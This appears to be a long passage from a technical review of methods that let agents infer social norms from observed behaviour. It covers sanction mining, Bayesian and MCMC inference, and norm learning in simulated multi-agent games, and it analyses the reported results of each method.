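In *Obligation Norm Identification in Agent Societies*, Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues (2010) find the missing event by comparing the sanctioned episodes with the others. Their algorithm mines the sanctioned episodes for frequent sequences, such as "pay, depart". It then searches the episodes without sanctions for longer sequences that contain the same events in the same order. In their example, two of the six episodes without sanctions include both paying and departing, and in both the customer tips after paying and before departing.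 "Pay, tip, depart" therefore scores 100 per cent, and the agent asks a neighbour whether customers must tip after paying. The prohibition algorithm could use the same kind of comparison to rule out harmless events such as eating.

The simulated restaurant had 25 customers who tipped, 21 who did not, and four waiters who punished some of the non-tippers. Agents found the tipping norm faster when they could see further, remember more and ask more neighbours. An agent with a fixed memory of five steps needed 99 rounds of inference to find the norm, while one that could lengthen its memory after a failure needed 28.

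The window size had a large effect on accuracy. With a window of one event, tipping was the only candidate in 5 per cent of rounds, one of several in 65 per cent, and missing in 30 per cent. It was the only candidate in 30 per cent of rounds with a window of two, 55 per cent with three and 85 per cent with five. A window of ten was no better than a window of five, because a customer in this restaurant performs at most five actions before a sanction. These figures come from 20 rounds, so each round accounts for five percentage points.

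The two thresholds, one for the sanctioned episodes and one for the comparison, determine how many questions an agent may have to ask. Lowering both from 100 to 50 per cent raised the number of candidates from 9 to 57. Savarimuthu and colleagues consider asking necessary because mining cannot choose between candidates that occur equally often. They acknowledge that a neighbour might lie, and suggest asking several neighbours or deliberately breaking a suspected norm to see whether a sanction follows. They leave testing both remedies to future work.

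### Rare, hidden and mistaken sanctions

An agent of this kind treats a lack of sanctions as a sign that the norm has lapsed. In one restaurant run, the waiters stopped punishing between iterations 300 and 600. Agents began to drop the tipping norm at iteration 400, none held it by 500, and all had recovered it by 850. Dropping the norm is right if the waiters no longer care about tips. But if every customer tips, the waiters have nobody to punish, and the agent would delete a norm that everyone follows. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* acknowledges this problem and relies on the agent relearning the norm from later sanctions.

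Another park experiment shows how easily this can happen. Agents could choose between a society with punishers and one without, and they went where their rewards were higher. The litterers gathered in the society without punishers and the non-litterers in the other. The two groups separated fully 100 iterations sooner when agents could also infer norms. After the separation, the society with a norm against littering had no litterers left, so a newcomer would see no sanctions there and infer no norm. *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (2016), by Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, makes a similar criticism and presents a method that also learns from compliant behaviour.

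Savarimuthu (2011), in *Norm Learning in Multi-agent Societies*, notes that mining also has difficulty when agents punish an offender by lowering its reputation score, because this produces no visible event. Delayed sanctions are a problem too. If a speeding fine arrives two days after the offence, the offence has probably dropped out of the agent's memory. Savarimuthu compares the approach with EMIL-A, an architecture whose agents also learn from messages about what is acceptable. These agents depend less on visible punishment, but they have to understand the messages.

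Some sanctions have nothing to do with a norm. Savarimuthu and colleagues did not test what happens when a rogue agent punishes at random, though they expect that asking punishers for their reasons would solve the problem. Such sanctions would matter in a learning population like that of Vinitsky and colleagues, whose agents zapped one another to get at food as well as to punish. In the park and restaurant scenarios, the punishers knew from the start what to punish, so the results do not show that mining works while agents are still learning both how to behave and what to sanction.

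### Sequences without conditions or deadlines

The agent can only find norms about what its log records. The competitive charger norm forbids unplugging a robot until its battery is full. If the log records "unplug" but not the state of the battery, the best norm the agent can find is that robots must never unplug one another, G ¬unplug, which also forbids unplugging a fully charged robot that stays on the charger.

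"Pay, tip, depart" is closer to a conditional norm. A person could read paying as the condition, tipping as the required event and departure as the deadline, and write G (pay → (¬depart W tip)), meaning that a customer who has paid does not depart before tipping. The algorithm does not make this translation. Savarimuthu and colleagues write the result as O(t|p), an obligation to tip given payment, which leaves out the deadline. Deadlines measured in steps are even harder to recover, because the restaurant simulation records an action that lasts ten steps as one event. Such a log would not record the five-step limit in the cooperative charger norm.

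Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues added one kind of condition in *Identifying Conditional Norms in Multi-agent Societies* (2011). In their park, agents may not litter within 10 metres of a bin. Once an agent has identified the norm against littering, it measures how far each punished litterer was from the nearest bin and keeps the largest distance. All 20 agents had the basic norm by iteration 270 and the correct distance by iteration 410. The designer tells the agents that distance from a bin matters, so they learn only what that distance is.

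Keeping the largest distance also makes the estimate sensitive to errors. A single mistaken punishment 30 metres from a bin would raise it to 30 metres, and later evidence could not lower it unless the agent dropped the norm. When Savarimuthu and colleagues reduced the true distance to 5 metres, agents learned the new value only after punishment had paused long enough for them to delete the old norm. The researchers also suggest using the method for payment deadlines, but did not test this.

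Neither littering nor tipping involves agents competing for the same thing. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* does describe a competitive norm, in an auction house that forbids anyone who has won three items of one type in a row from bidding for a fourth. The norm is only a motivating example and is not tested in the experiments. To find it, an agent would need a window of at least four events, a log that distinguishes types of item, and enough bidders who break the rule in public.

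## Scoring candidate rules by Bayesian inference

*Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020; first presented at a workshop in 2013) describes an observer that learns norms from obedience, by looking for options that agents could have taken but did not. Unlike a method that searches only sanctioned behaviour, it can learn from a society in which everyone obeys. Later work turned this idea into a calculation that updates the odds of each candidate rule with every observation, and then extended the search to rules of any length.

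### Avoided routes as prohibitions

The observer needs the agents' plan library, which lists the ways of achieving each goal. To travel from Aberdeen to Paris, for example, an agent might fly through London or Amsterdam. The library breaks tasks into smaller tasks as a grammar breaks sentences into phrases, so the observer can parse a series of actions to infer the goal. The observer then generates every other plan that would have reached the same goal from the same starting point.

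Anything that appears only in these alternatives becomes a potential prohibition. If a traveller goes through Amsterdam instead of London, the observer adds "do not pass through London when travelling" to its list. One later trip through London permanently removes this rule, because the basic algorithm assumes that nobody breaks a norm. For obligations, the observer starts with every possible one and deletes any that an agent did not fulfil.

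To allow for violations, Oren and Meneguzzi count the evidence for and against each rule and compare the ratio with a threshold. If travellers avoid London 40 times and pass through it twice, the ratio is 20, so the prohibition stays on the list at any threshold below 20. Storing counts for every possible rule takes a lot of memory, and Cranefield and colleagues considered this version impractical for any domain of reasonable size.

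Oren and Meneguzzi give no accuracy figures. They mention an unpublished test on a simulated road network. When all the drivers complied, the observer found the real norms, but it also listed many false obligations when it had seen only a few trips.

Agents also avoid things for reasons unrelated to norms. The flight through London may be more expensive, or another agent may be in the way. Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge that both would produce false prohibitions. Their algorithm assumes that agents do not interfere with one another, which is false for robots competing for one charger.

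### Odds for and against a norm

Oren and Meneguzzi then joined Cranefield and Savarimuthu to develop the 2016 Bayesian method, which learns from compliance, violations and sanctions. Agents travel through a graph, and each candidate norm restricts their routes. An obligation can require a route to visit node n at some point (F n), to go straight from node c to node n, or to visit n at some time after c. Each obligation has a matching prohibition, which gives six types of norm.

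The method compares each candidate N with the hypothesis that there are no norms, N₀. After the observer sees data D, it updates the odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × p(D | N) / p(D | N₀)

The prior odds were 0.5 for every candidate, so they did not affect the ranking. Cranefield and colleagues used odds because ordinary probabilities would require a complete list of hypotheses that exclude one another, and norms often overlap. For example, if only nodes b and c follow node a, "never go from a to b" and "always go from a to c" allow the same routes, so observation cannot distinguish them.

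The likelihood p(D | N) has two parts, and the first concerns the agent's route. The model assumes that, with probability p_comp, an agent decides to comply and chooses at random among the plans that do not violate the norm. Otherwise it chooses at random among all plans that reach its goal.

The second part concerns sanctions. Other agents detect a violation with probability p_obs and punish a detected violation with probability p_sanc. They also punish for unrelated reasons, such as malice, with probability p_pun at any step. The probability of seeing a punishment after a violation is therefore p_pun + (1 − p_pun) × p_obs × p_sanc. In the experiments, p_obs and p_sanc were 0.99 and p_pun was 0.01, so the probability of seeing a punishment was about 0.98 after a violation and 0.01 if there was no norm.

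Suppose four routes lead to a goal and one of them passes through node n. The candidate norm forbids visiting n. With these settings, each observation multiplies the odds of the norm by the following amounts:

| What the observer sees | If agents comply 99% of the time | If agents comply 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| A route that avoids n, no punishment | 1.33 | 1.23 |
| A route through n, no punishment | 0.0002 | 0.006 |
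| A route through n, then a punishment | 0.98 | 29 |

Observing ten routes that avoid n raises the odds that the norm exists about 17-fold at the higher compliance rate, even with no sanctions. A punished violation barely changes the odds at that rate, because the punishment is evidence for the norm, but the violation would be very unlikely if the norm existed. When violations are common, a punished violation is strong evidence for the norm.

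The detection probability determines how much an unpunished violation counts against a norm. If other agents noticed only one violation in ten, the missing punishment would multiply the odds by 0.9 instead of 0.02. An observer that overestimates this probability will therefore reject real norms that agents rarely enforce.

### Tests on a graph with seven norms

Cranefield and colleagues tested the method on a random graph of 35 nodes with seven real norms. They measured accuracy by behaviour, since differently worded norms can have the same effect. Precision is the share of the learner's own routes that complied with the real norms, and recall is the share of compliant routes that the learner's norms allowed. After 20 observations, averaged over 50 runs, the results were as follows:

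| Method | Precision / recall, agents ignore norms 1% of the time | Precision / recall, agents ignore norms 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 65% / 96% | 67% / 85% |
| Sequence mining | 45% / 5% | 5% / 1% |
| Plan recognition with a threshold | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Even when the agents ignored the norms completely, so that only sanctions revealed them, the Bayesian method reached 57 per cent precision and 74 per cent recall. A precision of 65 per cent still means about a third of the learner's routes broke a real norm.

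Cranefield and colleagues attribute the other methods' failure to inferring too many norms, which rule out nearly everything. That explanation fits plan recognition, which listed about 26 norms after 20 observations, but not mining at the lowest violation rate. There, mining listed only about eight norms, while the Bayesian learner kept the 18 with the highest odds. The comparison favoured the Bayesian method because the real norms came from its own rule language, which Cranefield and colleagues acknowledge.

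### Half a million exchanges between governments

*Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database* (Murali, Patnaik and Cranefield, 2020) applied the method to real events from GDELT, a database of events that software extracts from news reports. Murali and colleagues took one year of events between pairs of governments and grouped related ones into 513,906 sequences. They had no plan library for governments, so they trained a statistical model to predict each event from those before it and used this model as the no-norm hypothesis.

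The odds favoured 173 candidate norms over no norm. The highest-ranked was an obligation to consult the other country, which governments fulfilled in only 22.5 per cent of sequences. Sanctions followed about 1 per cent of the violations. The second was an obligation to consult in return when consulted, which governments fulfilled about half the time.

These scores show that adding the rule improves the prediction of events, but it could do so even if governments consult only out of habit. Murali and colleagues discuss this difference between normal and normative behaviour. They see the sanctions as some reason to treat the rules as real norms, but want social scientists to check the rules. The case for a norm of consultation is weak because sanctions are so rare and governments have many other reasons to penalise each other.

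### Searching a grammar of norms

The 2016 method needs a finite list of candidates. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (Cranefield and Dhiman, 2021) removes this limit by searching a language with infinitely many norms. It adapts a technique from *Bayesian Synthesis of Probabilistic Programs for Automatic Data Modeling* (Saad, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2019) for finding computer programs that explain data.

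The language comes from a probabilistic grammar, which builds each expression through a series of choices and assigns a probability to each choice. The first choice is whether there is a norm, and "no norm" has a probability of 0.5. Otherwise the grammar produces an obligation or a prohibition, sometimes with a permission as an exception. Further choices fill in details such as colour, shape and place. An expression's prior probability is the product of the probabilities of the choices that produce it.

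This prior favours short, general norms. Suppose one expression contains an obligation about red blocks, and another adds a permission for green blocks, which the obligation never restricted. Both explain any behaviour equally well, but the second needs more choices, so it has a lower prior and therefore a lower posterior.

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) sampling searches this language by a random walk. If the walk runs for long enough, it visits each expression in proportion to its posterior probability. Each step has two parts:

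1. *Proposal.* The program picks one node of the current expression's tree at random, deletes everything below it, and uses the grammar to generate a replacement. This might change "red" to "any colour", or replace a whole condition.
2. *Acceptance.* The program moves to the new expression θ* with probability min{1, (|θ| / |θ*|) × p(D | θ*) / p(D | θ)}, where θ is the current expression and |θ| is the number of nodes in its tree. Otherwise it stays at θ and counts it again.

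If the two expressions are the same size and the new one makes the data twice as likely, the program always accepts it. If the new one makes the data a quarter as likely, the program accepts it one time in four. This lets the walk escape from a mediocre rule that no single change would improve. The prior does not appear in the formula because the grammar already generates replacements with higher prior probability more often. The ratio of sizes corrects for the lower chance of picking a given node in a larger tree.

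Cranefield and Dhiman make one change, multiplying by 0.1 the prior of any norm that explains the data no better than "no norm", so that the walk spends less time on norms irrelevant to the task.

### Blocks, zones and a single true norm

In the main test, a simulated robot arm moves five blocks into any of three zones. Under the true norm, a block moved after a red block is placed in zone 1 must go to zone 2, but square blocks may go to zone 3 instead. To calculate the likelihood, the observer counts the zones that a norm allows for each block. When the obligation applies to a round block, the block may go only to zone 2, so a compliant robot puts it there with probability 1, compared with 1/3 if there is no norm. The observer also accounts for a known share of runs in which the robot ignores the norm.

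Cranefield and Dhiman varied this share from 0 to 55 per cent and ran three trials at each level. Each trial had ten random walks of 4,800 steps, and they discarded the first half of each walk. From the remaining sample, an observer can choose either the expression that occurs most often or the one with the highest prior times likelihood.

When non-compliance was below 25 per cent, the true norm or an equivalent one had the highest score. From 25 per cent upwards, "no norm" sometimes scored higher than the true norm because so much of the behaviour did not comply with it. The most frequent expression was often good enough to act on even when it was not the true norm. Its precision ranged from 77 to 98 per cent and its recall from 88 to 98 per cent.

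The frequencies are less reliable as probabilities. A standard measure of disagreement between the ten walks rose from 1.05 to 1.24 as the walks got longer, when it would have fallen towards 1 if they had settled on the same distribution. The scores do not depend on this convergence, so the walks can still be used to search for the best norm. On the earlier graph, the sampler had 68 per cent precision and 90 per cent recall when agents ignored norms 1 per cent of the time. When they ignored norms 30 per cent of the time, it did somewhat worse than the 2016 method on both measures. Its main advantage is the richer language, although Cranefield and Dhiman tested only one true norm in that language.

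### When fear of retaliation looks like a norm

The graph and block tests had no rivals, so the no-norm hypothesis could treat every available plan as equally attractive. In a competitive setting, this hypothesis has to describe what a self-interested agent would do. Suppose that a self-interested robot unplugs a charging rival in 30 per cent of opportunities, while a robot that follows the norm does so in 5 per cent. An observer gives the norm a prior probability of 10 per cent and then sees ten opportunities in which no robot unplugs another. If the opportunities are independent, the likelihood ratio is:

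(0.95 / 0.70)¹⁰ ≈ 21

The prior odds are 1 to 9, so the posterior odds are about 21 to 9, and the probability of the norm rises to about 70 per cent.

Now suppose that rivals retaliate, and that fear of retaliation reduces the self-interested rate to 6 per cent. The ratio becomes (0.95 / 0.94)¹⁰ ≈ 1.1 and the posterior is about 11 per cent, so the observer learns almost nothing from the same behaviour. It would need about 290 such opportunities to get as much evidence as ten provided before.

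This calculation keeps the norm-follower's rate at 5 per cent, but fear of retaliation might restrain norm-followers as well. If their rate fell to 1 per cent, the ratio would be 1.7 and the posterior about 16 per cent.

| Self-interested rate | Norm-follower's rate | Likelihood ratio after ten opportunities | Probability of the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 21 | 70% |
| 6% | 5% | 1.1 | 11% |
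| 6% | 1% | 1.7 | 16% |

Competition can therefore hide whether a norm exists. The 2016 method lets the observer weight plans differently, so it could account for retaliation, but Cranefield and colleagues used equal weights in their experiments.

### Looking where interest and norm diverge

An agent's behavior is informative only when self-interest and the norm would lead to different actions, as when a rival cannot retaliate. The same applies to the cooperative norm about leaving the charger. A fully charged robot's departure is evidence of a norm if the robot has nothing to do, but not if it has a parcel to deliver, since it would then have left anyway.

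An observer that can interact with the agents can create these situations. Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms*, studied this in the ultimatum game, where a proposer demands part of a sum of money and both players get nothing if the other player refuses. Their simulated proposer demands a weighted average of the amount its own values favour and the amount past responses suggest is normal. Suppose the normal demand is 500 out of 1,000 and the proposer demands 600. Its values might favour 700 and it might give equal weight to the norm, or its values might favour 600 and it might ignore the norm. If refusals then lower the normal demand to 400, the proposer will demand 550 in the first case and still demand 600 in the second.

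Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tried to separate such cases by accepting and refusing demands to produce new situations, and by asking "what if" questions about past ones. Both methods made the estimates more certain, and the questions needed fewer interactions.

Watching several agents also helps, because they share norms but have different desires. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) found that people reason in roughly this way. In the study, 200 people read short stories in which someone dropped litter or left a tray on a restaurant table. For each story, about 50 participants judged how likely a norm was after the violation, and the other participants' answers were used to calibrate the models. Participants who judged after the violation thought a norm was less likely than those who judged before it, but they thought it was more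 likely if an onlooker objected than if no one did.

For littering, a model in which norms affect both desires and actions matched people's judgements closely (r = 0.93), better than models with only desires (0.77) or only norms (0.46). For the trays, the model with only desires did just as well, so the evidence that people need both desires and norms comes mainly from littering.

The variety of groups matters as well as the variety of agents. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) separates what agents want for themselves from their concern for others, and shows that an agent's rewards remain ambiguous, even when the observer knows how altruistic it is, unless the observer sees agents in more than one group. An observer learns more from a robot that shows restraint both among rivals who retaliate and among rivals who don't than from one that always works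 with the same fleet.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) also infers shared constraints and individual preferences together, using demonstrations from experts whose objectives may conflict. A population still in training cannot yet supply expert demonstrations.

Learning agents also violate the assumption that each hypothesis predicts a fixed rate of behaviour. With the original rates of 30 and 5 per cent, each unplugging divides the odds of the norm by six. If the robots unplugged one another ten times early in training and then adopted the norm, the observer would need to see about 59 opportunities pass without an unplugging to return to its prior odds. Giving less weight to old observations would speed this up, but would also weaken the evidence from the rare situations in which a robot could have unplugged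 a rival safely and did not.

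## Inferring shared rules in games with several planning agents

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan use a planning program to predict what self-interested agents would do with and without each candidate rule, by computing an agent's best actions in each case. The agents in the game also infer rules themselves. Each one pursues its own reward, watches the others and obeys the rules it has come to believe in. This comes close to the whole problem of identifying norms in a group, because several agents with private interests learn explicit rules from one another.

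### Beliefs about norms as part of the game

The model is a norm-augmented Markov game. Besides a reward function, each agent i has a prior over sets of norms. For each set N, it gives the probability that the population will comply with those norms at least a share 1 − ε of the time. Observing the history h turns this prior into a posterior, P_i(N | h). The agent then tries to maximise its ordinary reward R_i minus the penalty it expects for violations:

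R′_i = R_i − Σ_N P_i(N | h) Σ_{ν ∈ N} C_i(ν) ν(h)

Here ν(h) is 1 if the agent's history violates norm ν and 0 otherwise, and C_i(ν) is the size of the penalty. Suppose a delivery robot would gain 0.5 by unplugging a rival, and a norm against unplugging carries a penalty of 1. If the robot is 80 per cent sure that the norm exists, the expected penalty is 0.8, so it does not unplug the rival. If it is only 40 per cent sure, the expected penalty is 0.4, so it does.

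The designer builds this penalty into the agent, so no other agent has to impose it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan left sanctions out of their experiments, partly because designers can often build a motive to comply into machines. Their experiments therefore show whether agents can learn the norms, but not whether a rival without the built-in penalty would obey them. The framework could include sanctions, which would give agents both evidence of a norm and a motive to follow it.

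The account of stability uses correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal, such as a traffic light, coordinates the agents. In a norm-augmented game, shared beliefs about norms serve as this signal. A set of norms is stable if the agents' beliefs concentrate on it and they comply with it often enough in such an equilibrium. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's game, a designer can make a strongly believed set stable just by raising the penalties, so stability does not show that the norms benefit anyone. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) also uses correlated equilibria to explain how norms emerge.

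### Apples, a river and territories

The test environment combines parts of three games from Melting Pot, DeepMind's collection of simulated worlds for several agents. Eating an apple adds 1 point to an agent's score, and each action subtracts 0.01. Apples regrow faster when more apples are nearby, and more slowly as a river fills with pollution, which agents can clean up. Colours mark each agent's territory, but any agent can enter it. Each agent's appearance marks it as a "cleaner", a "farmer" or an "egalitarian".

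Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan write a prohibition as a type of action and an effect that the action must not have. An obligation has a condition, a required result and a time limit τ:

| | Prohibition | Obligation |
|---|---|---|
| In words | Do not move onto a cell with apples in another agent's territory. | If the river is more than 30% polluted, a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps. |
| Action or condition | Move(m, c) | Dirt(r) > 0.3 ∧ Look(m) = C |
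| Forbidden or required result | Apl(c) ∧ Foreign(c) | Cleaned(m, r) |
| Time limit | none | τ = 20 |
| LTL for one agent and one cell | G (move → X ¬(apples ∧ foreign)) | G ((dirty ∧ cleaner) → F≤20 cleaned) |

The LTL versions are translations for comparison. (The published definition of a violated obligation refers to states after the end of the history, which appears to be an indexing slip. The examples make the intended meaning clear.)

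In most of the experiments, experienced agents follow five norms. Two forbid taking apples where too few are left and taking them from another agent's territory. The other three require farmers to pay cleaners, cleaners to clean the river, and egalitarians to clean it too. The territory rule is a competitive norm, since two agents cannot eat the same apple and only the norm protects the owner's claim. The rule about sparse orchards also limits how agents compete for apples, but it preserves the supply for everyone. The cleaning rules are cooperative norms, and the payment compensates cleaners for apples they could have gathered instead.

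This is a mild form of competition. No agent punishes theft in the experiments, and the planner leaves out strategic considerations, on the grounds that norms are meant to resolve them. The tests therefore avoid the problem of telling whether an agent is following a norm or fears retaliation. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that agents could learn to take a thief's apples in return, which would bring the problem back.

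### Two ways of planning

An agent cannot easily plan for obligations and apples together, because whether it has met an obligation depends on many past steps. The agents therefore switch between two simpler problems.

In the reward-oriented mode, an agent plans to collect apples and counts the penalties for breaking prohibitions, but ignores obligations. When the condition of an obligation becomes true, it switches to the obligation-oriented mode. The required result becomes its goal and is worth 1 point, but the agent still loses points for its actions and for breaking prohibitions. For example, a cleaner gathering apples would stop when pollution passed 30 per cent, walk to the river without taking anyone's apples, clean it and go back to gathering. The agent deals with multiple obligations in the order they arise. Planning in separate modes saves computation, but an agent gathering apples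 far from the river does not plan for the cleaning it may soon have to do.

Agents also need a way to act when they are unsure which norms exist. With *thresholding*, an agent obeys every norm it considers at least 95 per cent likely to exist. With *sampling*, it draws a set of norms at random according to its beliefs, obeys them for a fixed number of steps, and draws again. An agent that samples will therefore sometimes obey a norm it considers unlikely.

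### Learning from what the others give up

Agents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. For each candidate ν, the planner estimates the long-run value Q^ν(s, a) of each action a in state s for an agent that obeys ν. The learner assumes that others choose an action with probability proportional to exp(Q^ν(s, a)), so they usually take good actions but sometimes make mistakes.

Suppose an agent can step onto a neighbour's apple, which is worth 1 in the long run, or stay away, which is worth 0.5. A prohibition with a penalty of 1 lowers the value of taking the apple to 0. The agent then has a 62 per cent chance of staying away if the norm exists and a 38 per cent chance if it does not. Each time the learner sees an agent stay away, the odds of the norm rise by a factor of about 1.65. Starting from the 5 per cent prior that all the learners had for every candidate, the learner would need 12 such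 observations to pass the 95 per cent threshold.

The planner also helps answer the objection of Alcaraz and colleagues that rare actions may be irrelevant. If stepping onto the neighbour's cell were worth −1 even without a norm, staying away would multiply the odds that a norm exists by only 1.13. To make this comparison, the learner has to know what the other agents want and how the environment works. In the experiments, it was easy to know what the others wanted because an apple was worth the same to every agent.

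The learner assumes that all the other agents already know one shared set of norms, so it does not have to infer what each agent believes, including what that agent believes about everyone else. It can also pool evidence across agents, so three agents that avoid a neighbour's apples provide three observations of the same norm.

As a further simplification, the learner updates its belief in each norm separately, which is called a mean-field approximation. The 68 candidate norms form 2⁶⁸ possible sets, or about 3 × 10²⁰, far too many to compare. The learner instead keeps 68 probabilities and evaluates each candidate as if it were the only norm in force.

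### Five norms among 68 candidates

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan generated the candidate rules by combining features of the environment with numerical limits. The list contains 31 prohibitions and 37 obligations, although one prohibition appears twice. Some rules are plausible, such as cleaning the river at various levels of pollution, and others are arbitrary, such as never moving while facing east.

In the first experiment, one learner joined three experienced agents, one in each role, for 300 steps. The learner used thresholding and had a high penalty for violations. All the experiments used 13 runs per condition. The learner acquired most of the five norms within the 300 steps, while agents that learned from sanctions without a planner needed millions of steps. The comparison favours the planner because it started with a model of the environment and a list of possible norms that included the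 correct ones. The planner also needed more computation per step.

Recall is the share of the five norms that the learner accepted, and precision is the share of accepted rules that were among the five. The last two columns below convert these averages into approximate numbers of rules:

| Steps | Recall | Precision | Active norms accepted | Other rules accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
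| 150 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 225 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| 300 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 4.2 | 8.8 |

Watching for longer helped the learner find the active norms, but it also led the learner to accept more of the other rules. Between steps 150 and 300, the learner accepted about one more active norm and about five other rules. When the experienced agents followed only one norm, final precision was 0.06 and recall was 0.57. By the same conversion, the learner accepted about nine wrong or redundant rules, as it did with five active norms. Precision is therefore higher with five active norms mainly because there are more correct rules to find.

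The payment rule was the hardest of the five to learn, and average belief in it was only 0.4 after 300 steps. A farmer had to chase its cleaner around the map to hand over apples and often failed, so the learner tended to conclude that there was no such obligation. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan argue that a better learner would distinguish agents that try and fail from agents that have no obligation.

### Why the learner accepts too many rules

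Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan checked individual runs to see where the extra rules came from. Some described side effects of the environment. For example, learners came to believe that nobody may move when the river is more than 55 per cent polluted. The experienced agents followed no such rule, but they cleaned the river regularly, so it rarely or never became that dirty.

A rule can gain support even if its condition never arises and it seems to make no difference to what anyone does. The planner may be the reason. If agents had to stand still whenever the river was dirty, they would have another reason to keep it clean, so the cleaning that the learner observes may count as evidence for the rule. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan did not test this explanation.

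Such a mistake has no effect until circumstances change. If the river became very dirty, a learner with this belief would lose 1 point for every step it moved and gain only 1 point for cleaning. From a few steps away, it would do better to stand still while the pollution got worse.

Other extra rules overlapped with the real norms. An egalitarian that cleans whenever pollution passes 30 per cent also complies with a rule to clean above 40 per cent. Because the learner evaluates each rule as if it were the only one, it counts the same behaviour as evidence for both.

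Suppose each has a prior of 5 per cent, and cleaning is three times as likely when a rule requires it. The learner sees five cleanings at 45 per cent pollution, which either rule would explain, and five at 35 per cent, which only the 30 per cent rule would explain. The two ways of calculating give these beliefs:

| Candidate | Each rule separately | All combinations together |
|---|---|---|
| Clean above 30% | more than 99.9% | 99.6% |
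| Clean above 40% | 93% | 5% |

When the learner considers combinations of rules, the 30 per cent rule accounts for all the cleaning, and belief in the other rule returns to about its prior. Statisticians call this explaining away. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest inferring beliefs about single norms first and then combining them into beliefs about sets, which might restore this effect with a manageable amount of computation.

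A redundant rule does much less harm than a false one. A learner that believes both cleaning rules behaves the same as one that believes only the real norm, yet the precision score counts the redundant rule as an error. Cranefield and colleagues avoided this by scoring the learner's behaviour instead of its list of rules. The published figures do not separate redundant rules from false ones, so a precision of 0.32 overstates, by an unknown amount, how often the learner would misbehave. But for a person who wants to read the norms, a list of 13 rules that contains four of the five real ones is a poor result whether the other nine are redundant or false.

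### What the norms did for the group

The second experiment compared groups whose experienced agents followed all five norms with groups whose experienced agents followed none. With the norms, total reward kept rising and the share of orchards where apples had almost stopped regrowing stayed low. Without them, total reward did not keep rising and the share of such orchards increased rapidly. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan report both results only as curves.

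In tests of smaller sets of norms, the cleaning obligations raised reward the most. The rules against picking apples in sparse orchards had little effect, possibly because saving apples for later meant eating fewer now.

These results show that this set of norms is good for the group, but they are weaker evidence of what learning contributed. Three of the four agents knew the norms from the start and would have kept the river clean whatever the newcomer learned. Comparing a newcomer that learns the norms with one that ignores them would have measured this contribution.

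### Passing norms to new agents

Norms also have to survive as agents leave and newcomers arrive. In the third experiment, six agents, two in each role, lived for a fixed number of steps. When an agent died, a new one with the same role but no knowledge of the norms took its place. Three experienced agents were present at the start, and all the agents sampled which norms to obey.

The prohibition on emptying orchards persisted even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Everyone followed it, so a newcomer had five other agents to learn from. Agents did not reliably pass on obligations, even with lifespans of 600 steps, and the groups eventually forgot all the ones they had started with. This surprised Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan because the learner in the first experiment had acquired most of the obligations in 300 steps.

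Part of the explanation is that a newcomer could learn the cleaner's duties from only one other cleaner, and only when the river was dirty. Sampling probably made this worse, because the agents redrew their norms every ten steps and gave up a task halfway if they no longer drew the obligation to do it. An agent that gave an obligation a probability of 50 per cent would draw it twice in a row only a quarter of the time. Others would then see a cleaner walk towards the river and turn back, which would lower their belief in the obligation and make them more likely to give up as well.

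Thresholding would avoid these interruptions, but agents would then never try a rule they did not already believe strongly. The obligations disappeared because the agents' method of handling uncertainty made obligations hard to carry out, so an outside observer who saw only a record from late in the run would find little trace of them.

### Three learners and no teachers

In the fourth experiment, all three agents, one in each role, learned at once. Each started with a 5 per cent belief in every candidate rule and redrew its norms every 15 steps. At these odds, an agent's first draw contains 3.4 rules on average, so each agent begins by testing a few rules at random.

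When an agent follows a possible rule to test it, the other agents cannot tell that it is only a test. They assume that everyone else already knows the norms, so if the agent stands still while facing east, they treat this as evidence of a rule against moving east. As their belief in the rule rises, they become more likely to draw it from their own beliefs and comply with it, which gives the first agent evidence for the rule too. The agents can therefore come to share a norm even though their assumption was false at the start.

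By step 300, groups had settled on some norms with an average belief of at least 95 per cent. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tracked both the arithmetic and the geometric mean of the agents' beliefs. The geometric mean is the better sign of agreement because it falls further when one agent dissents. If two agents believe a rule at 95 per cent and the third at 5 per cent, the arithmetic mean is 65 per cent but the geometric mean is only 36 per cent. The geometric mean rose late and sharply, while the arithmetic mean rose gradually. The curves cover only the five leading norms that ended above the threshold, so they don't show how often groups reached agreement.

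Many of the norms that emerged were useless. The table gives some of the most frequent:

| Rule | Runs out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Do not move if the river is more than 55% polluted. | 8 |
| Do not move if the river is more than 60% polluted. | 8 |
| Egalitarians clean the river if it is more than 30% polluted. | 8 |
| Do not move while facing east. | 6 |
| Do not enter another agent's territory. | 4 |
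| Do not take apples from another agent's territory. | 4 |

(The published table prints these frequencies as percentages below 1, but the values match fractions of 13 runs. It also lists two rules twice with different frequencies, so the counts are approximate.)

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan blame the useless norms mainly on the built-in penalties, which make an agent obey any rule it believes in, whether or not the rule helps the group. They expect better norms from agents that choose more strategically which rules to follow. Competitive norms about territory emerged without anyone enforcing them, but only in a minority of runs.

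The experiment shows that agents can reach agreement on explicit norms while all of them are still learning, but only their beliefs about norms changed. Each agent could already plan and had a model of the environment, and all of them shared a list of candidate norms and a built-in preference for complying. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, the agents' skill at the game changes too, so an observer who predicted their actions with a competent planner might mistake their early lack of skill for compliance with a norm.

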